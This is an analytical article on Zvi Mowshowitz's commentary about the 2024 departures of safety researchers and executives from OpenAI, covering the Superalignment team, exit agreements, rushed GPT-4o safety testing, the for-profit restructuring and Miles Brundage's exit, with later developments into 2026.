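# Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's autumn 2024 departures

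## Mowshowitz, his newsletter and OpenAI before September 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Between September and November 2024, a number of senior people left OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Several had worked on safety or on preparing for more powerful systems. Mowshowitz wrote about the exits as they happened and treated them as evidence of how the company would behave as it got closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His interpretation relied heavily on events in the ten months before the departures began, and on a view of OpenAI that he had largely formed by the end of May.

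### The newsletter

Before writing about AI, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company. During the pandemic he wrote a weekly post about COVID. In a podcast interview, Complex Systems' *Bet on it*, he recalled how a suggestion that he write about AI instead of COVID grew into a full-time job. According to the notes to another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, the weekly post was more than 10,000 words long.

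Mowshowitz says he publishes about five posts a week, one of which is the AI update. The update opens with what language models are and are not useful for, then covers everyday harms and new products. It also covers catastrophic and existential risk, the part he hopes readers will stay for. Headings recur from week to week, and one of them, The Mask Comes Off, became his label for OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control. He covers large events in separate posts, and the ones on OpenAI form a series.

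Much of any Mowshowitz post consists of long quotations from statements, tweets and press reports, with his comments underneath, so readers can usually see what he is reacting to and decide whether they agree. But he chooses the quotations, shortens them (mostly without marking the cuts), and says he publishes too fast to check every fact. His May 2024 post on OpenAI at first listed Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who still worked there, among the people who had left. He corrected the post in place and apologized.

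### A nonprofit in control

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit. Greg Brockman, a cofounder and its president, later recalled that the founders realized they would need far more capital than anyone had imagined, and so proposed a for-profit structure to serve the mission. The resulting company, governed by a nonprofit board, could take investment and pay its staff in equity. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and the company warned investors that they might never make any money.

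OpenAI presented this as a safeguard, because a board that answered to no shareholder could stop a chief executive from cutting corners on a dangerous technology to ship products or please investors. Mowshowitz pointed out in November 2023 that in practice the board could hire or dismiss the chief executive and choose its own members, but do little else, so any serious disagreement would come down to whether to dismiss him. The nonprofit still controlled OpenAI in September 2024, as Hetzner (2024) noted in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, though Altman was by then planning to shed it.

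OpenAI's board suddenly removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, according to CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and within days replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Ten days after the dismissal, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* described Altman and Brockman back at work as if little had changed. Adam D'Angelo was the only old director to keep a seat. Mowshowitz named the affair the Battle of the Board and read it as a fight for control that Altman had started by trying to push out a director, Helen Toner, over an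 academic paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic. He granted that nobody outside knew the board's full reasons, thought Altman was sincere, and considered the fight unfinished because the new board was not obviously Altman's. His claim that Altman started the fight rests on press accounts of internal emails. The later independent investigation did little to settle the question because, Tech Brew reports, it ended without a written report.

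### The departures of February to August 2024

William Saunders, one of the first to leave OpenAI, resigned on 15 February and answered "no comment" when asked why. He had worked on Superalignment, the team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. On 11 April the company fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. In his 20 May post *OpenAI: Exodus*, Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI might have had no choice, but judged from public information that the breach was technical and harmless. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left by 18 April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

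On Tuesday 14 May, both leaders of Superalignment resigned. Fortune (2024) was already asking whether the team responsible for safety was losing its people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman in November and later publicly regretted it. In a warm farewell, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Jan Leike wrote only "I resigned", then explained why that Friday. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into security, monitoring, preparedness and alignment for the next generations of models, and that it was not on course to get these right. In a widely quoted line, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

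Two people who had led the same team gave opposite forecasts within a week. I think Leike's deserves more weight, because departing employees at that time had strong financial reasons to say something pleasant.

Altman and Brockman replied jointly that the company needed a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and that studying real systems would guide the way forward. Mowshowitz found nothing new in this. He asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, to list anything in the statement that had not already been public, and reported that none of the items was new.

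OpenAI disbanded Superalignment and spread its remaining members, about 25 people, across other groups. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's responsibilities without a dedicated team. In August he left for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment research, and said that a lack of support for such work at OpenAI was not the reason. His statement counts against explaining the exits simply by a lack of support for safety work. Brockman began a sabbatical the same week, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, treated the moves together as a wider loss of leadership.

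### The promised computing power

When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that. Its regular quarterly budget was far smaller, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. (Both resigned in September 2024.) Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the Battle of the Board, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to win such arguments. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

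It was unclear whether OpenAI had broken its promise, because nobody had defined how to measure the 20%, one source told Kahn. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or next to nothing until the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, ten months in. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, since it covered only a share of the chips secured by July 2023 and the company's stock of chips was growing fast. Mowshowitz dismissed these qualifications and called the promise a lie. Even without going that far, the generous reading does not help OpenAI much, because it dissolved the team before a late delivery could fall due and did not announce another use for the computing power. The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of its reporting.

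### The exit agreements

The reason earlier leavers had said so little came out the same week in May. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2024) reproduced, Piper wrote that it banned them from criticizing the company for life, and that even admitting it existed was a violation. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, pay they had already earned that was likely worth millions of dollars.

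Many OpenAI employees received more of their pay in "profit participation units" than in salary. The papers they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or forfeit the units. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims, and few people gave the requirement much thought, but the document they received on leaving also contained the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause. Even those who signed might be unable to sell their units, because they could sell them only at events that OpenAI organized, and OpenAI could exclude them. Kokotajlo refused to sign, giving up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. He seems to have been the first to refuse.

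Altman wrote on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents with such clawback terms and Altman's signature, and Mowshowitz did not believe the denial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that by 23 May the company had apologized, removed the wording from its standard contract and begun releasing most former employees from the ban. The subject continued into June, when Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covered an open letter asking for a way for employees to raise the alarm if AI companies endangered safety.

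### "Half the safety staff"

By the autumn it was common to read that half of OpenAI's safety staff had left. The figure comes from a single count by Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024) that about 16 of some 30 people who had been working on issues related to AGI safety remained. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, published on 26 August, Goldman described this loss of about 14 people, or 47%, as "nearly half".

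Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, so he was counting from outside, though he still had friends doing this work there. Both numbers include only people concerned with the dangers of future AGI, not the staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. Some of the 16 had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. Goldman names ten of the people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, and includes a reply from a spokesperson, who defended OpenAI's safety record without disputing the count.

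Some later reports overstated the number. Obsolete wrote that more than half of the employees focused on AGI safety had left. Windows Central wrote that more than half of the Superalignment team had left, although by August that team had been gone for three months. The original figure is striking enough, since it means a small specialist group lost almost half its people in well under a year. Kokotajlo did not think they had planned it together, and described "people sort of individually giving up".

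### What Mowshowitz concluded in May

Mowshowitz called the May exits "quite bad" because of how many departures had accumulated. He wrote that the resignations of Sutskever and Leike, on their own, might have been personal fallout from November, or Sutskever might have had an exciting project and taken Leike along. But he counted seven safety people, many of them senior, who had left in six months, and compared this with Leike's earlier estimate that Superalignment had about twenty members. He called leaving a costly signal, meaning an act that persuades because it requires a sacrifice. The argument is reasonable, but the arithmetic is loose. Kokotajlo was not on the Superalignment team, and OpenAI had fired two of the seven, who therefore signaled nothing by leaving.

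The exit agreements led Mowshowitz to stop assuming that former employees who stayed silent had nothing alarming to say. He still took their silence as evidence against an imminent disaster, since people who thought OpenAI was about to destroy humanity would presumably break their agreements. But he feared that OpenAI would handle AGI irresponsibly when the time came, and that Altman was using power plays to remove those who worked on the problem. He also rejected the idea that the company could not afford safety research, given how easily it raised money, and thought a clash of cultures fitted the facts better. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* had similarly argued that people wrongly blamed safety work for Altman's dismissal and that the work lost priority after he returned.

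Mowshowitz had a low opinion of the research itself and agreed with critics that OpenAI's particular approach to controlling superhuman systems would not work. He was troubled instead by the loss of people who cared about the problem and had some authority inside the company.

His weakest evidence came from a game in which he asked three chatbots to rank the ten people who had mattered most to AGI safety at OpenAI. He found that over 70% of those named had left, and wrote that this was "enemy action". Several had gone years earlier, including Dario Amodei, who left to found Anthropic. A reader then asked GPT-4o the same question about people who had advanced OpenAI's capabilities, and found that 60% of them had left too. In a list of ten, the difference is about one person, which suggests that OpenAI had trouble keeping prominent people of every kind.

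Mowshowitz's way of weighing departing employees' statements also poses a problem. If a bitter farewell counts in full and a friendly one may be due to contract terms, hardly anything they write can count in OpenAI's favor. The company's release of former staff from such terms should have eased this problem, but Mowshowitz thought the release inadequate because it was probably not binding and OpenAI still decided who could sell their equity. By the end of May he was advising readers not to take jobs there, even if they thought the fears about AI overblown. He added that if all this was not enough for the new board to dismiss Altman, the nonprofit structure had proved irrelevant in practice.

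## Murati, McGrew and Zoph leave as a for-profit plan is reported

On the morning of 25 September 2024, Mira Murati told Sam Altman that she was leaving OpenAI, and she announced it publicly a few hours later. She had worked there for six and a half years and, as chief technology officer, ran much of the company from day to day. Altman then announced the resignations of Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, the vice president who ran post-training, the stage in which researchers turn a newly trained model into a usable assistant. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI intended to end the nonprofit board's control of its business. Mowshowitz covered the departures and the reported plan together in his next weekly issue, AI #83, titled *The Mask Comes Off*.

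### What they said on leaving

None of the three departing executives criticized OpenAI, and Murati gave hardly any reason for leaving. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, quoted her as wanting "the time and space to do my own exploration". McGrew wrote that he was ready for a break and that the release of o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, made this a good time to take one. Zoph, who had built the post-training team with John Schulman, called his exit "a personal decision" about the next phase of his career and said he was very optimistic about OpenAI's future.

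Altman told staff that Murati, McGrew and Zoph had "made these decisions independently of each other and amicably", and that Murati's timing made it sensible to announce all three departures at once. He admitted that the news was abrupt and gave Murati's reasons: no time is a good time, a slower exit would have leaked, and she wanted to leave while OpenAI was doing well. A fear of leaks would explain why she didn't tell staff, many of whom were shocked, according to Bloomberg. It explains less well why she didn't tell Altman until the morning of the announcement, since he had little to gain by leaking the news.

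Altman did not name a new chief technology officer. Mark Chen became senior vice president of research and would lead research with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said this had long been the plan for replacing McGrew someday, though it was happening early. Josh Achiam became head of mission alignment, a new post, and Matt Knight became chief information security officer. All of them would report to Altman, as would the two product executives. Altman wrote that he had spent most of the past year on the non-technical parts of the company and would now focus mostly on the technical and product parts. Much of Murati's authority therefore seems to have passed to him. Mowshowitz quoted Altman's announcement without comment, although it is better evidence for Mowshowitz's view of where power was going than the exits of McGrew and Zoph are.

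### The plan that Reuters reported

Reuters' unnamed sources said the business would become a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. The nonprofit would remain as a minority shareholder. Investors' profits would no longer have a cap, and Altman would own equity in OpenAI for the first time. Meyer and Goldman (2024), in *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention*, explained that OpenAI was under pressure to restructure because training leading models had become enormously expensive and the investors paying for it expected returns. They suggested that investors might also want a chief executive with money at stake and a leadership team with no ties to the attempt to remove Altman.

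Bloomberg put Altman's possible share at 7%, and Hetzner repeated the figure. At the reported valuation of $150 billion, that would be worth about $10.5 billion. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit was "core to our mission" and would continue to exist, but did not explain what the nonprofit would do.

### Mowshowitz's argument

Mowshowitz described Murati as the last person at OpenAI who had visibly opposed Altman in November 2023. Her exit followed those of several cofounders and half the safety staff, and he wrote that Altman was the only person in the old OpenAI pictures who was still there. He concluded that most people who were connected with safety or had opposed Altman, even briefly, were now gone.

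Mowshowitz then counted the board itself among the departures, since the plan would remove its power to stop Altman. He quoted OpenAI's 2015 founding statement that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and complained that nobody had argued that the change would serve the nonprofit's mission. He could not see how the change was legal, and he thought directors who allowed it would be breaching their duties.

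From this, Mowshowitz concluded that people could not count on AI companies, and OpenAI in particular, to act responsibly, keep promises or stay within their own corporate structures, so laws would have to restrain them. Governor Gavin Newsom was days from deciding whether to sign or veto SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Mowshowitz called the week's news the strongest closing argument for the bill that he could imagine.

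He was more careful about Murati's motives. He wrote that the real reason "could be actual anything", though he found the timing and her part in the Battle of the Board suggestive. He also wrote that Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had predicted her departure with 75% probability. In *An OA update*, written in March 2024, Gwern gave 75% to Murati either leaving or taking "some sort of clearly diminished role" by the end of the year, and 90% to the same for Ilya Sutskever. This forecast is looser than Mowshowitz described, but it still deserves some credit, because Gwern made it six months ahead, believing that Altman had won the power struggle, and both did leave. Gwern did not think losing Murati mattered very much, and called her competent but not critical.

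### Who had opposed Altman

Of the three people who resigned that day, only Murati fits the pattern. There is no public evidence that McGrew or Zoph opposed Altman in November 2023. McGrew had been on the company's side of the dispute over safety resources, since he told the Superalignment team that its requests for more chips had failed. Zoph thanked Altman and Brockman warmly and returned to OpenAI in 2026.

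Mowshowitz's claim was about Altman's opponents, nearly all of whom had gone, but it also matters who else left. If people who never crossed Altman were also leaving in large numbers, the opponents' exits are weaker evidence of what drove them out. Meyer and Goldman found that of the 11 original cofounders, only Altman and Wojciech Zaremba still worked at OpenAI full-time. Brockman, who had resigned in solidarity when the board dismissed Altman, was among the absent. Adam D'Angelo is an exception to the rule, because he voted for the dismissal but kept his seat on the board.

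The remark about old pictures is accurate for at least two of them. Fortune (2024) printed a March 2023 photograph of four executives and observed that only Altman was still actively working there. Marcus, in *OpenAI's slow-motion train wreck*, made much the same point with a magazine cover that showed Sutskever, Brockman, Murati and Altman. But the remark is wrong as a description of the old leadership. Brockman was on leave until the end of the year and was still OpenAI's president in 2026. Zaremba had not left, and according to Wingfield's *OpenAI's Weird Week*, he posted a 267-word farewell to his three colleagues that Friday.

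### Murati's part in November 2023

When Mowshowitz wrote, the case for calling Murati an opponent of Altman rested mainly on a March 2024 New York Times report. As Isaac (2024), a reporter at the paper, summarized it, Murati had gone to the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before it dismissed him. She denied having complained to the board.

Much more came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company went to trial. The evidence included a list of complaints that Murati had written in September 2022 and apparently given to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the list at length. Murati objected to "constant panic", shifting priorities and hearing about Altman's concerns from other people. By some accounts she later gave Sutskever screenshots and other material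 about Altman, and he took his case to the board in a 52-page memo. Former director Helen Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

After the board dismissed Altman, Murati worked to bring him back. The two exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, and she told him she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could help undo the decision. Her name came first on the staff letter demanding his return. Toner called her "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and said she had shown no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her. She said she had still wanted him to stay because OpenAI "was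 at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Mowshowitz was right that Murati had played a part against Altman, and her part was probably larger than Mowshowitz could have known. It is harder to say she left over safety. Fortune (2024) mentioned reports that she had warned the board of "a race to the bottom on safety", but in her deposition she called her concerns "completely management related". The two can overlap. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, she also testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed to go before the company's deployment safety board, which would be both a management problem and a safety problem.

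Murati's testimony makes it easy to believe that she no longer wanted to work for Altman, but it does not establish that he pushed her out. Mowshowitz implied that he had when he wrote that her exit would warn others against challenging "the king". She had kept her job for ten months after the Battle of the Board, and her resignation surprised much of the company.

### The rushed tests of GPT-4o

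A week later, in *AI #84*, Mowshowitz discussed a Wall Street Journal article by Deepa Seetharaman on the strains of turning OpenAI into a business. The article contained stronger evidence about safety than the resignations had. Executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o in May 2024 before Google's annual developer conference, to draw attention away from their larger rival. Safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. Their first findings, based on incomplete data, indicated that the model was safe enough to release. After the launch, according to people familiar with the project, a further analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, its ability to change people's beliefs and get them to do potentially dangerous or illegal things.

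Mowshowitz would have released GPT-4o. He did not think it was dangerously persuasive, and because it barely advanced the state of the art, he thought it reasonable to test it less than a true frontier model. He objected that management had overridden the safety process merely to announce the model before Google made its own announcement. "Why should we think that process will be followed later, when it matters?" he asked. Some people mocked the story by asking where all the harm from GPT-4o was, and he replied that they had missed the point.

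This is a good argument, though his own concession weakens it a little. A company that cuts short the testing of a model it has good reason to think harmless may behave differently with one it fears. But OpenAI could have decided in advance that GPT-4o needed only light testing. Instead, according to the Journal, it kept the full requirement and then denied its staff the time to meet it. It is less clear how serious the breach was. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium in its August 2024 safety report on the model, and its rules still permitted release at that level. The passage Mowshowitz relied on also gives no figures.

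At OpenAI's developer day, Altman said the company works out where capabilities are heading and then works to make the resulting system safe. He called o1 both the most capable and the most aligned model the company had made. Mowshowitz objected that a developer who leaves safety work until the capabilities exist will always be tempted to rush it. He added that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even before release, either during internal testing or if someone stole it.

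The Journal also reported that Murati had repeatedly delayed launches, including search and voice products, because she thought they were not ready. This may be the best reason to think that OpenAI lost a restraining influence when she left, though "not ready" could refer to quality as easily as to safety. Schulman had said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he left for Anthropic, but according to the Journal he had told colleagues he worried that OpenAI's original mission was becoming less important. He was also disappointed that an attempt to bring Sutskever back had failed. Murati and Brockman had visited Sutskever at home to ask him to return, and when he was seriously considering it, Brockman called to withdraw the offer.

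OpenAI disputed one claim in the article, made by current and former employees, that Altman had been largely detached from daily business. In his message of 25 September, Altman said he had spent most of the past year on non-technical matters, which partly supports the claim.

According to the Journal, OpenAI had grown from 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700. Mowshowitz noted that even if nobody had left, most of the staff must have arrived after the Battle of the Board. He expected the research culture to give way to one centered on products. Meyer and Goldman estimated from LinkedIn profiles that OpenAI had at least 3,500 employees, which would make the newcomers an even larger majority. A researcher who had recently left told them that OpenAI had become "just another flashy tech co".

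Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed and said the company still prioritized research. Mowshowitz accepted that spending on capabilities research might well be growing while the culture shifted toward products. He objected that OpenAI had starved its safety research, which Brown's assurance about research in general does not address.

### What became of the bill and the plan

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, three days after *The Mask Comes Off*. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, even if they weren't used in risky settings. The departures supported having some law more than they supported this bill, which would not have kept Murati at OpenAI or preserved the nonprofit's control. It would, however, have required developers to write and follow safety plans, which is relevant to a company that rushes its own tests. A year later Newsom signed a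 lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Within a week, Mowshowitz found a partial answer to his legal question about the for-profit plan. The Journal explained that a charity can transfer its assets to a company if it receives at least their value in return, which matched his understanding of the law. He still called the plan theft and asked whether the nonprofit would get anything like a fair price. OpenAI had a strong incentive to finish the conversion within two years, because investors in its new $6.6 billion funding round could ask for their money back if it took longer.

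The reported plan later changed. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October, it completed a reorganization that made the business a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Altman received no equity in the deal. Mowshowitz had therefore dismissed the board's formal power too soon, although that power means little if the directors are unwilling to use it against Altman. These events support his broader conclusion fairly well, since OpenAI had been prepared to give up the structure it once presented as a safeguard, and state officials enforcing existing charity law helped preserve part of it.

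### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati's "exploration" led to a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which she founded in early 2025 with Zoph among her cofounders. Schulman became its chief scientist and McGrew an adviser. Altman may have been right that the three resignations were independent, but Murati and Zoph were in business together within months. Starting a company is also an ordinary reason for a prominent executive to leave, even without a disagreement about safety.

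By January 2026, investors valued Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, at $12 billion, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026), but it was losing staff to OpenAI. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026) reported that on 14 January Murati announced she had "parted ways" with Zoph, by then the chief technology officer, and named Soumith Chintala to replace him. The same day Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said Zoph was returning with his colleagues Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz.

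Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", while Simo said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Fortune (2026). According to Zoph's account in Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026), Murati acted only after he had given notice. Simo's remark is consistent with Zoph's account but does not rule out misconduct.

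Zoph was OpenAI's head of enterprise AI sales when he left the company for a second time, five months after returning, according to Field (2026), in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) called this June exit "unexplained". In August he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research, as Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat (2026) reported in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*. He had spent six years at Google before first joining OpenAI.

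## Miles Brundage leaves and the AGI Readiness team is dissolved

On 23 October 2024, four weeks after Murati resigned, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years and that the company was splitting up AGI Readiness, the team he led. The three executives who left in September had said very little about their reasons, but Brundage published several thousand words, which readers interpreted in quite different ways.

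### What Brundage did at OpenAI

Brundage started as a research scientist on the policy team, became head of policy research, and finally advised the executives and the board as senior adviser for AGI readiness. He called this last post "essentially my dream job" in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. His teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outsiders look for ways to make a model misbehave. They had also driven the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them.

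As senior adviser, Brundage thought about how ready OpenAI was to handle increasingly powerful AI and how ready the world was to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. The AGI Readiness team advised the company on both. CNBC's report, which NBC DFW published as *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, grouped the team with Superalignment, although Brundage's team worked mainly on policy rather than technical research.

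Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, observed that Brundage's job had narrowed over the years. He had once worked on safety testing and current questions of AI governance. Then OpenAI hired policy heavyweights, including Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, and Chris Lehane, a political strategist, and Brundage was left with preparations for AGI. Meyer suggested that losing his economists to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, may have finally prompted him to leave. This is a guess, and Brundage's post mentions no such grievance.

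### His three reasons

Brundage said he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. He gave three related reasons and found it hard to say which mattered most.

The first was how much he was giving up by staying. He had no time for some of the research he thought important, and OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, and he had helped write OpenAI's rules, but for him the limits had "become too much". Obsolete took this to mean that OpenAI policed his publications too harshly, but left out that he thought some limits were reasonable. Part of the post suggests that the limits might have restricted what he could say about international competition. Brundage argued that treating AI as a race between democracies and autocracies would encourage corner-cutting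 on safety and make an attack on Taiwan more likely. Obsolete noted that Altman was among the prominent people promoting such a race.

His second reason was to be less biased, and to be seen that way. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and he thought the public was right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He also believed policymakers needed to act faster, and that people often dismiss calls for urgency as hype when they come from industry. He would lose some inside information by leaving, but he thought public evidence was enough to justify the urgency.

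Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about OpenAI's gaps, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside. A commenter quoted by Obsolete inferred that the executives weren't listening, reasoning that Brundage would have had more to tell them later. That is plausible, but an adviser can also run out of new advice when executives do listen.

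The post's friendly tone calls for some caution because Altman commented on a draft and OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next project with funding, API credits and early access to models, without reviewing what he published. Brundage disclosed all of this. He had not decided whether to accept the offer, because the support might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

### Ready now or on track

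Brundage's best-known line was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most advanced models. By readiness he meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He disliked the term AGI because it suggests a single threshold, and his team had been developing a scale of levels.

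He immediately added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the claim controversial, and that being ready now was a different question from being "on track to be ready at the relevant time".

Brundage did not say whether OpenAI was on track. He wrote that the answer would depend on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how difficult safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

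This makes his claim weaker than Jan Leike's warning in May, which was about whether OpenAI was on track. It is much less surprising that a company is not ready for a technology it has not yet built.

Much of the coverage lost this distinction. CNBC quoted Brundage's statement without either qualification. Meyer included the remark about OpenAI's leaders but stopped just before the words about being on track. Obsolete quoted the whole sentence, but its subheading said only that Brundage thought the world was not ready for powerful AI.

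Brundage was probably right about OpenAI's leaders. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning that "no one is prepared" for what comes next, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm on AI* (2026). His warning came almost two years after Brundage's post, when AI was far more capable, which also makes it harder to believe that the labs had been on track.

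### Where the team went

Brundage explained what would happen to the team in his farewell message to colleagues, which he also posted publicly. The economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently" and would now report to Chatterji. The other members would join various teams. Brundage was also working with Josh Achiam to move some projects to Mission Alignment, the team Achiam had been building since the September reshuffle. He did not name a successor as adviser to the executives and the board.

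In the same message, he urged his colleagues to speak up. Some had told him they were sad to lose someone willing to raise concerns, which suggests that some of them had been leaving the job to him. He objected to the assumption that only certain people could raise concerns, and thought people almost always overestimated how much doing so would hurt them. OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink", he wrote, so employees had an obligation to speak their minds, kindly, even when it was hard.

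OpenAI told CNBC that it fully supported Brundage's decision and was excited to learn from his work. Its statement was entirely about him and gave no reason for dissolving the team.

### Mowshowitz's comment

Mowshowitz covered the resignation in *AI #87*, under the heading "Another One Bites the Dust". He quoted the post at length, including the sentence about being on track, and added two short paragraphs of his own. He was puzzled that Brundage advised people to consider working at OpenAI while giving up what seemed to be one of the best jobs there for helping. He suggested that Brundage was distinguishing technical safety work, which people can do best inside a lab, from the policy work he cared about most, which he needed to be outside to do.

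That is roughly right, but Brundage made a less sharp distinction. He thought policy research was more likely than safety work to benefit from being done outside OpenAI, but he wanted some people inside to push for good policies, and he also valued independent safety research. He encouraged people to work on capabilities and products too, if they used their influence to make these safer. He argued that because regulation determined so little about frontier AI, a great deal depended on who worked at the companies. Mowshowitz disagreed, and had been advising readers since May not to take jobs at OpenAI.

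Obsolete suggested another explanation for the advice. A safety researcher who leaves unhappy can criticize the company publicly. That adds to the pressure on it and may make regulation more likely, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from joining. Losing those recruits matters little if the leadership will never change, but it could do harm if the leadership might, and then it makes sense to leave quietly. This would explain Brundage's tone, but Obsolete also allowed for a simpler explanation, that he had few complaints.

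Mowshowitz worried that Brundage's voice "was badly needed inside OpenAI", but was also excited to see what Brundage would do next. According to Obsolete, Brundage had been one of the first to sign the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, and Mowshowitz did not present the exit as a defeat for an opponent of Altman. Brundage's departure fits Mowshowitz's claim that people concerned with safety were leaving, but not the claim that Altman's opponents were.

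*AI #87* does not discuss the end of the AGI Readiness team, and its long quotation from Brundage's post omits that part. In the next issue, *AI #88*, Mowshowitz mentioned it in one sentence of the introduction, among other OpenAI news, and made it the subject of the section "The Mask Comes Off." He had not put Brundage's resignation under that heading, so he seems to have seen the dissolution as the stronger sign of where OpenAI was going.

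### A reorganization or a loss of scrutiny

The dissolution could have been an ordinary reorganization. The team's leader was leaving, and a company with a new chief economist would naturally put its economists under him. Brundage's phrase "until recently" suggests that their move began before he announced his exit. OpenAI also kept other safeguards, including its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

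Rosie Campbell's resignation a few weeks later is evidence that something was lost. Campbell had worked closely with Brundage on policy research and had led the Policy Frontiers team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. In her farewell message, she wrote that after Brundage's departure and the end of AGI Readiness, she could pursue OpenAI's mission "more effectively externally". She had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility of digital sentience. She was glad OpenAI had supported such unusual research, but she no longer saw a place for herself to continue it there.

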